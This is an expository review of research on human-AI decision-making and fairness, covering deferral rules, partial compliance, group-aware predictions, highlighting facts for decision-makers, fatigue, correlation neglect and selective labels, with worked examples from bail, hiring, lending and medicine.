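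However, a shared algorithm may be impossible. Suppose a lenient judge shortens sentences for 90% of low-risk white defendants and 80% of low-risk Black defendants, while a strict judge does so for 40% and 30%. To be safe for both judges, an algorithm must recommend shorter sentences for at most 40% of the white defendants and at least 80% of the Black defendants. This gap of at least 40 points exceeds each judge's own gap of 10, so no algorithm meets the conditions for both.

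*Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) describes a method that models the systematic difference between people's decisions and a fairer set of decisions, then recommends consistent corrections that people can understand. People may find these corrections easier to use and be more willing to follow them, but accepting only the corrections that favour one group could still widen a gap between groups.

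"Any pattern of compliance" covers only patterns that depend on the recorded facts, the group, the recommended probability and chance. People often decide whether to follow advice based on information the algorithm doesn't have. Suppose 100 creditworthy applicants from group 0 have files that look identical, and a loan officer would approve 60 of them based on impressions from interviews. A safe algorithm recommends approving 70, chosen at random because it cannot tell them apart. If the officer accepts the algorithm's rejections but not its approvals, an applicant gets a loan only if both would approve, which happens for about 42 of the 100. If the officer ignores the algorithm for group 1 and still approves 80% of its creditworthy applicants, the gap in approval rates grows from 20 percentage points to 38, even though the algorithm met all three conditions.

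## How a person's beliefs change the effect of a prediction

Ge and colleagues guard against any pattern of compliance without asking why people follow some recommendations and ignore others. People may do this because they combine the model's prediction with beliefs they already hold about the groups. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess study a person who wants to be accurate but overestimates the difference between two groups. They prove that this person can make more unequal decisions with a prediction that ignores group membership than with one that uses it.

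### Combining a belief with a prediction

The person knows the recorded facts and group in each case and estimates a number, such as how well a job applicant would score on a test. Disparity here means the difference between the estimates for two applicants with the same recorded facts but from different groups.

The person making the decision starts with a belief about each group's average, then sees one of two predictions. Both predictions average the past scores of people with the same recorded facts as the applicant. A *group-blind* prediction includes people from every group, while a *group-aware* prediction includes only people from the applicant's own group.

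In the paper's basic example, half of the past cases come from each group, and the person is equally unsure about both groups. After seeing a group-aware prediction, the person's estimate is

*w* × group's past average + (1 − *w*) × earlier belief about the group

where

*w* = *mτ*² / (*mτ*² + *σ*²)

Here *m* is the number of past cases from the group, *τ* measures how unsure the person is about the group's true average, and *σ* measures how much individual scores vary around that average. The prediction therefore has more influence when it is based on more cases or when the person is less certain about the average.

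After seeing a group-blind prediction, the person applies the same weight to the overall average:

*w* × joint past average + (1 − *w*) × average of the two earlier beliefs

The person then adds half of the believed difference for the group they rate higher and subtracts half for the other.

Suppose an employer believes that group 1 averages 66 points and group 0 averages 46, when the true averages are 62 and 58. With 12 past cases per group, *τ* = 10 and *σ* = 20, the weight is 1,200/1,600 = 0.75. The table assumes that the past averages match the true ones. The last column gives the average squared distance between the estimates and the true group averages.

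| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, group-blind | 60 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Model alone, group-aware | 62 | 58 | 4 | 0 |
| Employer alone | 66 | 46 | 20 | 80 |
| Employer with group-blind prediction | 69 | 49 | 20 | 65 |
| Employer with group-aware prediction | 63 | 55 | 8 | 5 |

The group-blind prediction of 60 is higher than the employer's overall expectation of 56, so the employer raises both estimates by three points. But the prediction gives the employer no reason to revise the difference between the groups, because groups averaging 70 and 50 would also produce a joint average of 60. More data would not change this, so with 100 past cases per group, the group-blind prediction would still leave the difference at 20 points, while the group-aware one would shrink it to 4.6.

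### The theorem and its limits

The general theorem does not need the bell-shaped beliefs of the basic example. It assumes that the person would still expect a difference of at least *δ* after learning the joint average, whatever that average turned out to be, and that the true difference is smaller than *δ* but not negative. With enough past cases from both groups, it is then very likely that

difference with group-aware prediction < *δ* ≤ difference with group-blind prediction

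The right-hand part holds because a group-blind prediction is only a noisy measure of the joint average, and no value of that average would bring the person's expected difference below *δ*. The left-hand part holds because both the group-aware predictions and the person's estimates approach the true averages as cases accumulate.

A second theorem shows that when the biased person decides, using group membership in the predictions makes the decisions both more accurate and more equal, whereas when a model with plenty of data decides alone, it makes them more accurate but less equal.

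With little data, the group-blind prediction can be more accurate, because an average over everyone is less noisy. In the example, a model deciding alone would be more accurate on average without group membership until it had 100 past cases in total. An employer who slightly exaggerated the difference, believing it to be 8 points instead of 4, would also be more accurate with the group-blind prediction based on 24 cases, although the 8-point difference would remain.

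The disparity result depends on the person overestimating the difference between the groups. If the employer already knew the true difference was 4 points, either prediction would leave the difference in the employer's estimates at 4 on average. If the employer believed that the groups were equal, the group-blind prediction would keep the estimates equal, while the group-aware one would create a difference of 3 points.

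The employer also has to be willing to learn. Someone who completely distrusts the model gives it a weight of zero, so the difference stays at 20 points with either prediction. The theorem excludes people whose beliefs no amount of data could change, as well as some people who are much less sure about one group than the other. For example, an employer who was certain about group 1 but unsure about group 0 would respond to a surprisingly high joint average by raising the estimate for group 0, which would narrow the difference even without a group-aware prediction.

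Better information also cannot correct prejudice. An employer who knew the true averages but marked group 0 down by 16 points out of prejudice would have the same 20-point difference, and group-aware predictions would not change it. If past scores understated group 0's ability, a group-aware prediction would pass that error on to the employer.

Gillis and colleagues expect similar results for facts that closely track group membership, so removing these facts from a model could also leave a biased belief uncorrected. Using group membership may be illegal, but their result does not necessarily mean that every prediction has to use it. In their model, an employer could learn during training the true average for each group among applicants with the same recorded facts. The employer would then no longer exaggerate the difference between the groups and could use predictions that ignore group membership.

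### What happened in experiments

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores on a six-question maths test. For each test-taker, they saw age, gender, education and an average score from earlier test-takers. Participants earned more for accurate guesses.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions, each using a different average. The average covered all earlier test-takers, those in the test-taker's age range, or those with the test-taker's age range and education. For each of these groups, it either combined men and women or included only people of the test-taker's gender.

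Women had scored higher than men overall. Participants guessed that men did better when the averages combined men and women. When the averages were separate, the difference between their guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero. This comparison weights the test-takers to match the original group of 396, in which women were less likely to have a degree.

The result changes when the men and women have the same mix of ages and education. Participants then guessed similar scores for men and women when the average combined both genders. With separate averages, they raised their guesses for women more than for men, which made the gap larger but closer to the true one. An earlier version of *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* attributes women's higher scores in this comparison largely to educated women, particularly older ones, who outscored similarly educated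 men.

The balanced comparison is closer to the theorem, which concerns people who differ only in group membership, but it doesn't show the exaggerated difference that the theorem requires. Participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to maths scores among women, rather than assuming that women are worse at maths. The experiment therefore supports the broader claim that group-aware information can correct a mistaken belief, but it only weakly tests the theorem. The researchers also labelled these results preliminary and did not measure participants' beliefs about gender beforehand. A 2025 summary of *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* concludes more cautiously that excluding group membership "can have unintended consequences for fairness".

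A group-blind model might also lose people's trust. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Woemmel, 2024) describes a hiring experiment designed to separate this effect from any loss of information. Participants estimated the chance that each of eight candidates had scored in the top half on a maths and science test. They then saw an algorithm's predictions, revised their estimates and decided whom to hire. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some learned that the algorithm did not use gender.

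Woemmel ran the experiment with 1,251 people and focused on the 728 who did not expect women to score higher. Among them, the odds of hiring a man while rejecting an otherwise identical woman were 63% higher when the algorithm ignored gender. Telling participants that it ignored whether a candidate's birth month was odd or even had no significant effect. Participants revised their estimates slightly less after seeing the gender-blind predictions, though the difference could be due to chance. Those with stronger beliefs about gender did not react more strongly.

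The 63% figure leaves out decisions that favoured women, so it overstates the overall effect. Across all decisions by these 728 people, those with the gender-blind algorithm hired 51.1% of the men and 48.6% of the women, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment still suggests that if leaving out gender does not make a tool less accurate, its designer should say so as a precaution.

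Even accurate information about groups may not change everyone's mind. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) reports an experiment in which employers' responses to information about the productivity of Black and white workers depended on their implicit biases. If the employer in the earlier example gave the group-aware prediction a weight of 0.3 because it contradicted a stereotype, the difference would fall from 20 points to 15.2, whereas it would fall to 8 for the more open-minded employer.

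### Learning a correction to the person's decisions

A designer could instead tell people how their decisions need to change. *Learning Representational Disparities*, by Ravishankar, Shah and Neill, describes a neural network that learns such a correction from past decisions and their outcomes. In the paper's main example, a housing agency decides who gets a voucher, and the outcome is whether the applicant finds a home. If landlords discriminate, giving vouchers to the same share of each group will not lead to the same share of each group finding homes.

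The network turns an applicant's group and recorded facts into a few intermediate values, then uses them to predict the agency's decision. A fairer version of the decision uses one extra intermediate value:

log-odds of a fairer yes = log-odds of the agency's yes + *v* × max(0, weighted sum of the applicant's group and facts)

The log-odds of a yes are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. The two versions differ only in the extra term, so its weights show which facts the correction uses and how strongly. Another part of the network predicts the outcome from the decision, the group and the recorded facts.

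Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

*a* × gap in outcomes + *b* × size of the correction + *c* × error in predicting decisions + *d* × error in predicting outcomes

The gap is the difference between the groups' shares of good outcomes under the fairer decisions. The size of the correction is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Measuring size this way pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. In the experiments, *a* was 0.99, *b* was 0.01, and *c* and *d* were both 1,000. The network thus first learned to imitate existing decisions and outcomes, then searched for a small correction that closed the gap.

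For example, suppose the agency gives vouchers to 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, and only the voucher affects whether they find a home. The two groups' log-odds differ by about 0.81. The network can close this gap with two weights of 0.9, one leading into the extra value and one leading out, whose product adds 0.81 to the log-odds for minority applicants and raises their share to 60%. Equal weights give the smallest total for a product of 0.81. Ravishankar and colleagues proved that training finds this kind of solution when the network has suitable starting weights and group membership is the only recorded fact.

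The researchers tested the method on German credit records, American income records and Heritage Health's patient data. None of these datasets contained both a human decision and a later outcome, so they treated an existing label as the decision and simulated the outcome. In the income data, the label they used as the decision was whether someone earned more than $50,000.

The table shows the remaining gap between men and women in the income data, in percentage points. The comparison method, Learning Fair Representations, is designed to make decisions independent of group membership and does not account for what happens afterwards.

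| Simulated bias after the decision | Learned correction | Learning Fair Representations |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the bias in decisions | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Offsets half of it | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Offsets all of it | 0.4 | 11.1 |
| Reverses it | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| None | 0.5 | 1.2 |

When later bias already offset the bias in decisions, outcomes were equal before any correction. The learned correction left the decisions almost unchanged, while the older method removed the bias in decisions and so created an 11-point gap in outcomes. When there was no later bias, the learned correction lost most of its advantage, and in the German credit data the older method left the smaller gap, at 1.5 points compared with 2.4.

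The correction doesn't necessarily help the disadvantaged group. In one run on the income data, where 53% of men and 33% of women had a good outcome, the network reduced the gap without raising women's chances. It did this mainly by subtracting 0.70 from the log-odds for men recorded as husbands, which by itself would lower a 50% chance of a positive decision to 33%.

No real decision-maker saw these corrections. Because the approach works from the decisions themselves, it can be used without knowing whether a bias comes from mistaken beliefs or from prejudice. But the person still has to accept the correction, and a loan officer told to be stricter with married men might reasonably refuse.

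### When the person has different aims

People whose aims differ from the designer's may reject even accurate advice. In Woemmel's experiment, about 26% of participants made hiring decisions that their own final estimates could not explain, mostly in favour of women.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that shortlists options for a person to choose from. People sometimes misjudge which option they would like best, and the algorithm may rank the options differently than they do.

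Suppose a driver prefers route 1 to route 2, and route 2 to route 3, but confuses the first two 10% of the time. A navigation app with the same preferences would offer routes 1 and 2, so the driver would still choose route 2 10% of the time. An app that ranked route 3 above route 2 would offer routes 1 and 3, and the driver would always choose route 1. The app with different preferences helps more because it removes the option that the driver confuses with the best one.

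One algorithm often has to serve many people with different preferences. Song and colleagues proved that the algorithm with the greatest total benefit never chooses its shortlist at random, although finding that algorithm is computationally hard in general. But in some cases, only a partly random algorithm can make every type of person better off than choosing alone would.

The paper does not consider fairness between groups, and it measures success by the person's own preferences. If a manager prefers to hire men, an algorithm that serves the manager well could be worse for women. But a designer could use the same mechanism to counter that preference. Suppose the best of three applicants is a woman, the second-best is a man, and the third is a much weaker man. A manager who slightly overrates men might choose the stronger man from the full list but would choose the woman if the shortlist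 contained only her and the weaker man.

This shortlist would correct the decision without changing the manager's beliefs, but it would deny the second-best applicant a chance because he was a strong rival. A manager who refused to hire women at all would also choose the weakest applicant instead. A shortlist can correct a mild bias, but an employer would have to take the decision away from a manager with a strong one.

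### Showing facts instead of a prediction

An algorithm can also help by selecting a few facts from a long file. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) argue that these facts are easier to verify than a prediction and easier to combine with what the person already knows. They compare a *naive* reader, who takes the highlighted facts at face value and assumes the rest are typical, with a *sophisticated* reader, who also draws conclusions from which facts the algorithm chose.

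For a naive reader and unrelated yes-or-no facts, the best rule is to highlight the facts furthest from what the reader expects. Suppose 90% of applicants have a degree, 50% have worked in the industry and 5% have led a team. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, an applicant with industry experience but no degree or leadership experience differs from the reader's expectations by 0.9 on the degree, 0.5 on industry experience and 0.05 on leadership. If the algorithm can show only one fact, it should show that the applicant has no degree. If it had to show the same fact about everyone, the best choice would be industry experience, which varies most, but the reader would then wrongly assume that this applicant probably had a degree.

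A sophisticated reader could learn even more, because the algorithm's choice of which fact to show can work as a code. But finding the best code is NP-hard, even when the algorithm shows only one fact, and a naive reader would miss the code. In one of the paper's examples, one fact is worth 0 or 1 and another is worth 0 or 9. A code that reveals everything to a sophisticated reader leaves a naive reader with an average squared error of 10.25, which a simple rule would reduce to 0.25. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

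One study tested simple rules for choosing which facts to show about a home, using simulated readers and data on 44 characteristics of about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the readers' errors by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than price, because a fact that is usually informative can mislead in an unusual case.

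The main model assumes that readers have correct beliefs and share the designer's aims, so it does not show that highlighting would correct a biased person. The same rule could still counter a stereotype. An employer who expects women to do badly in maths would be surprised by a woman's high score or a man's low one, and the algorithm would highlight both. But the designer would have to know what the employer believed. The algorithm might also treat a man and a woman with the same high score differently, by showing the employer her score and leaving his out.

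## What the methods assume about people and past records

Each family of methods depends on assumptions about how people decide and what past records contain.

| Method | Example | Assumes that the person | Needs records of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | Madras and colleagues | makes the same errors on each kind of case, whatever the rule passes on | the person's decision and the correct answer for the same cases |
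| Limiting disparity | Charusaie and Samadi | also says yes equally often to each kind of case | the same, plus group membership |
| Choosing among several people | Keswani and colleagues | has strengths and biases that do not change | many answers from each person |
| Advising in some cases only | *Should I stay or should I show?* | responds to a prediction as people did in the past | decisions with and without the prediction, and correct answers |
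| Recommendations that stay fair under partial compliance | Ge and colleagues | has a known policy without the model, but may follow any recommendations | enough decisions to estimate that policy for each kind of case |
| Group-aware predictions | Gillis and colleagues | revises beliefs about groups as the laws of probability require | past outcomes in every group |

### People who tire and learn

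People make more mistakes as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a study in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. Their method, FALCON, uses both the case and the number of cases the person has already decided in the session. In their simulations, the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. One example curve for a 100-case session starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases and drops to about 73% after 60.

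Only cases passed to the person cause fatigue, so passing one on can lower the person's accuracy on all later ones. The usual loss does not include this effect. FALCON instead learns by trial and error which choices produce the highest number of correct decisions over a whole session, with a penalty for passing on too many or too few cases.

The researchers averaged accuracy over different divisions of work between person and model. On photographs from 100 categories, FALCON reached 74.0%, against 71.0% for the best earlier method. On slides of colon tissue, it led by less than a point. In another test on the photographs, which used fatigue patterns the methods had not been specially trained for, FALCON led by 2.5 points when the person barely tired and by 4.2 points when the person tired quickly. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session.

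Fatigue can look like bias, although the experiments did not compare groups. Suppose a radiologist finds 78% of cancers in the morning and 66% in the afternoon, regardless of the patient's group. If 70% of group A's cancer patients and 30% of group B's come in the morning, the radiologist finds 74.4% of the cancers in group A and 69.6% in group B. Learning to defer would treat this as a difference in skill and might send group B's scans to the model all day. Changing the schedule or giving the radiologist fewer scans in the afternoon would be better.

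A person's error rate can also change with the mix of cases they see. Pesenti and colleagues describe the *prevalence effect*, in which people searching images for a target make more errors when no more than 10% of the images contain it. Suppose 15 of 100 scans show a disease, and the model handles 40 of the scans, including 12 of the 15 with the disease. The person then sees the disease in only 3 of the remaining 60 scans, or 5%, so an estimate of their error rate from the original mix may be too low.

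People also learn from the system. Noti and Chen's participants, for example, picked up the algorithm's tendencies from constant advice. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) study an algorithm that chooses which facts to show a person who misjudges how much some of them matter. In their main example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk by multiplying each test result by a weight and adding up the results. The tests are unrelated and have the same variance, so showing a test adds (true weight − doctor's weight)² to the expected squared error, while hiding it adds (true weight)².

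| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if shown | Error if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 |
| Test 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Test 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should show tests 2 and 3, for an error of 0.0925, and hide test 1, the most informative one, because the doctor would overreact to it. But if the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Hiding test 1 gives an error of at least 0.09 for every patient, so its cumulative error is larger by the third patient.

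Noti and colleagues proved that the algorithm can do as well as possible by showing the same set of facts every time. The more its designer values future accuracy, the more informative that set becomes. A method that adapts to a person's current mistakes can therefore preserve them. For example, if a rule stops passing group B's cases to a caseworker who judges them badly, the caseworker loses the chance to improve. The theory assumes that people discover the truth with practice, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether release would have been safe.

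### When one decision affects the next

Trials of a model's advice often show the advice in a random half of cases and compare decisions made with and without it. This comparison is reliable only if seeing advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that this holds for judges. In the Dane County trial, one judge saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge in that position might ignore the score even when it is shown, to stay consistent across cases.

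Raji and Liu model how likely a judge is to follow a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view. In one version, this likelihood rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees advice. In another, it falls as the judge sees more high-risk warnings, because the judge can act on only a limited number of them. In a third, it falls as the judge sees the algorithm make mistakes, so the judge must be able to learn the outcomes of cases.

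Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points, and that a judge who has seen no advice has a 50% chance of following a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view. In the first version, this chance rises by 0.4 times the share of cases with advice. In the second, it falls by 0.4 times the share of cases with a high-risk warning, and half of all advice is assumed to be such a warning. The table shows the measured rise in the detention rate under two designs.

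| | Both judges see advice in half their cases | One judge always sees advice, the other never does |
|---|---|---|
| More advice makes judges follow it more | 14 points | 18 points |
| More warnings make judges follow advice less | 8 points | 6 points |

If the court plans to show advice in every case, the second design measures the relevant effect. The first design understates that effect if people follow advice more when they see it more often, and overstates it if they follow advice more when it is rarer. It is hard to know which applies. Noti and Chen found that online workers followed advice more when it was rarer, so a trial that showed such people advice in half of their cases would overstate its effect.

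Imai, Jiang and their colleagues tested for such effects in Dane County and found no significant sign of them. But their test changed only which cases had advice, not the share of cases that had it, so Raji and Liu argue that it could not detect an effect of that share.

These distortions could also create misleading differences between groups, because they grow as the algorithm's recommendations diverge from the judge's usual decisions. Raji and Liu simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how the simulation assigned advice altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges' responses came from the researchers' formulas, so this does not prove the real trial was misleading.

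Raji and Liu recommend assigning advice at random to judges as well as to cases. This requires many judges, since with only two, a difference in their decisions could reflect how strict each judge is rather than the effect of the advice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge how much new information advice gives them. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating advice as independent of one's own information when both rest partly on the same evidence.

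One of their examples concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, its flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooked this would believe the chance was 83.1% and might treat someone who was probably healthy.

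In their general model, the person estimates a number using general knowledge, information about the case and the AI's advice. Each source has a *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If these precisions are *p*, *h* and *a*, and *T* is their sum, the expected squared error of a person who neglects the overlap is

1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

where *λ* is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The error is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI alone. The table uses *p* = *h* = 1 and *λ* = 0.6.

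| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Person with AI |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |

Advice from a weak AI makes this person perform slightly worse, even though it contains some new information. Advice would help at any level of precision if the overlap were below one-half. If the overlap were above three-quarters in this example, the person with the AI would never be the best of the three options.

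Amin and colleagues do not compare groups, but overlap could differ between them. If the AI's precision were 0.2 for both groups and overlap were 0.3 for group A and 0.6 for group B, advice would reduce the error for group A from 0.500 to 0.479 and raise it for group B to 0.504. A tool that is equally precise for both groups could therefore help one and harm the other, and an audit of the tool alone would miss this.

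Some evidence suggests that professionals neglect the overlap between an AI's information and their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how people work with AI, cites an experiment in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, but also gave them too little weight. Amin and colleagues' model covers only the first mistake, because it assumes that people know how precise the AI is.

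The model also implies that a sufficiently precise AI will always do better alone than with a person who neglects the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. A person who accounted for the overlap correctly would never make the AI's estimates worse, so this conclusion depends on people not learning to do so. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to recognise shared evidence and training AI to predict what people miss.

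### Steering people who notice

A designer who knows how a person distorts advice could distort it in the other direction. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study algorithms that do this. In their main example, a decision-maker turns a recommended probability into a final one as follows:

final odds = *δ* × (recommended odds)<sup>*γ*</sup>

The odds are the probability of a good outcome divided by the probability of a bad one. *δ* measures leniency, and *γ* measures sensitivity to the recommendation. Suppose a loan manager has *δ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, and an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. If the algorithm shows 80%, the manager acts as if the chance were 67%. The algorithm has to show 94% for the manager to act on 80%.

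The same method can offset a bias. One of Xu and Dean's judges is more lenient towards women. For a man and a woman who should both get a decision of 0.4, where higher is better for the defendant, the algorithm recommends 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman. It can learn the judge's pattern from past cases in which its recommendations were unadjusted, provided that defendants who looked alike to the judge sometimes had different scores. But it cannot steer a judge who refuses to consider the right decision, such as one who rules out a lenient sentence for a particular crime.

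A judge who discovers the distortion can undo it. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 50%, but the judge wants to double everyone's odds and act as if it were 67%. The algorithm shows 33%, which the judge's doubling brings back to 50%. Once the judge works this out, the judge quadruples the odds to reach 67% again. The algorithm then has to show 20%, and after the next round 11%. Eventually almost everyone receives a recommendation close to zero, and the judge learns nothing from it.

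Xu and Dean prove that if the algorithm and the judge anticipate each other, the algorithm can communicate only a range that contains the ideal decision. They assume that the algorithm can determine the ideal decision exactly and that the judge has no further information. Real courts would rarely meet both assumptions.

Strategic reactions also limit the guarantee of Ge and colleagues, which covers people whose final estimate falls between their initial one and the recommendation. A judge who suspects that the system understates white defendants' prospects might raise an estimate from 70% to 80% after seeing a recommendation of 70%, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

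Even honest advice can affect people differently depending on how it is presented. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which people performed better when told that the AI had passed a case on, without seeing its prediction. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a similar message led clinicians to miss more treatments. Gao and colleagues' method therefore learns from data how to present advice, when to consult a person and how to combine the answers. It can adjust to a new cost of consulting people without retraining, but it needs past data on each way of presenting advice.

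### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Even if people never changed, past records might not show how well they decide. Outcomes are often missing for cases decided one way, a problem called *selective labels*. The following invented example has two groups of 100 defendants, and 20 in each group would fail (miss court or reoffend) if released.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not fail | 72 | 45 |
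| Released, failed | 8 | 5 |
| Detained, would not have failed | 8 | 35 |
| Detained, would have failed | 12 | 15 |
| Judge's error rate among recorded outcomes | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's true error rate | 16% | 40% |

The court has outcomes only for the defendants it released, and 10% of them failed in each group. These outcomes make the judge look equally reliable for both groups, but the judge needlessly detained 35 people from group B and only 8 from group A. The records don't show these errors because the court couldn't observe what the detained people would have done if released.

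A rule trained on these records could make the problem permanent. If a model errs in 20% of cases in each group, passing every case to the judge looks best because the judge's recorded error rate is only 10%, but the true overall error rate is then 28%. Passing only group A's cases to the judge would lower it to 18% and spare group B most of the judge's mistakes. Recording every detained defendant as a failure would not help, because the apparent failure rate would be 28% in group A and 55% in group B, when the true rate is 20% in both.

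A common correction, *inverse-probability weighting*, gives more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. The court released half of group B, so if the records held no other useful information, each released member would count twice. The estimated failure rate would still be 10%, because the judge chose whom to release using something outside the records, such as demeanour. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses this limitation in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes doctors observe. The paper estimates the missing outcomes from experts' judgements of what would have happened to the other patients, but experts who share the original doctors' bias may repeat it.

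Some comparisons don't require the missing outcomes. In the Dane County trial, the unknown number of defendants who would fail if released cancelled out. Leitão and colleagues suggest comparing decision-makers by how many people they detain and how many they release who then fail. They also describe a method that learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In fraud detection, for example, a declined purchase earns nothing whether or not it was fraudulent. But this method still needs a human decision on every past case.

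A system that passes some cases to people creates another gap, because the cases the model keeps no longer have human decisions. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer therefore cannot update from the records it produces in ordinary use, even though fraudsters change tactics and analysts change their habits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model system that keeps learning while in use, but the system receives the correct answer only for cases it passed on, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. If such a system rarely passed on one group's cases, it would learn little about its mistakes on that group.

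Recorded outcomes can also be biased. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 40% of the reoffenders in group A and 80% in group B. The records show reoffending rates of 8% and 16%. Perfect predictions would then appear to have false positive rates of 13% in group A and 5% in group B, because reoffenders who were never arrested would count as false positives. Limiting the gap between these rates would push the system away from perfect predictions. None of the fairness criteria can correct this, because all the error rates depend on recorded outcomes.

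### Learning from a few decisions

Methods that choose among several people also need information about how each person decides. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to learn this from as few as 20 decisions per person. One shared model turns a person's past answers, with the images and correct answers, into a short numerical summary and uses it to predict whether that person would be right about other images. The model is also trained on its own predictions for unanswered images when its confidence in them is at least 95%. The researchers then use the data set, completed with the model's predictions, to train a rule for passing cases on. The same summaries let the rule adapt to new people.

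Ramgolam and colleagues report that, on three sets of images, accuracy quickly approached what the rule would achieve with every person's answers. But their ten simulated people were unusually easy to learn about. Each was always right in some categories and always wrong in the rest, so one answer per category was enough to show how that person behaved.

Bias is harder to detect. Suppose a moderator errs on 15% of posts in one dialect and 30% in another, and the system has ten of the moderator's decisions for each dialect. There is about a 29% chance that the moderator made no more errors in the second dialect than in the first. Pooling decisions across people, as Madras and colleagues suggest, could still miss a moderator with an unusual bias.

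### Planning for the worst case

The risk scores used in Dane County always give the same recommendation for the same facts, so nobody knows what would have happened if they had recommended something else. To find better scoring rules, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, consider every pattern of outcomes consistent with the data and a stated assumption. They then choose the rule that compares best with the existing one under the worst of these patterns.

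One of the scores adds up points for a violent charge, a pending charge and earlier convictions, and flags anyone with at least four points as a risk for violent crime. Suppose 6% of unflagged defendants with three points commit a violent crime, and the designer assumes that one more point, without a flag, would change this rate by at most four percentage points. The rate for unflagged defendants with four points would then be between 2% and 10%. If their recorded rate with a flag is 5%, removing the flag could lead at most 5 more defendants in every 100 to commit a violent crime.

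Whether to remove the flag depends on how heavily a crime is weighted. If avoiding one unnecessary flag counts as a gain of 1 and a crime counts as a loss of 10, removing the flags from 100 such defendants gains 100 and loses at most 50, so the new rule is safe. If a crime counts as a loss of 30, the possible loss is 150 and the existing rule stays.

The real analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, with the score available to the judge in 948 of them, and reached a similar result. The researchers could safely classify some defendants as lower risk when they set the cost of a violent crime low enough, but the method kept the existing score when they set it high. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the overall recommendation between cash bail and release without payment.

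The guarantee limits the chance that the new rule has a worse overall outcome than the old one, but the rule could still become worse for one group while improving for another. The method also changes the old rule least where data are sparse, so existing unfairness towards a small group would probably remain. Few agencies have data as good as those from this field experiment.

### What people still add to stronger models

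Passing cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is better than the model on some of them, often because the person knows something the model does not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Most of those experiments used older systems that only sorted cases into categories.

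The review also describes a test with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors who could use it had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, versus 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access could have scored much higher by adopting its answers. Models have improved greatly since then, and doctors would probably have less to add in the same test today.

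A written test gives doctors and the model the same information, so it cannot measure what a doctor learns by examining a patient. As Amin and colleagues note, the overlap between a person's information and an AI's can change when the AI gains new kinds of input. A language model that reads clinical notes may already have much of the information that an older risk score lacked. Bail judges probably keep more of an advantage because their tools are often still simple checklists.

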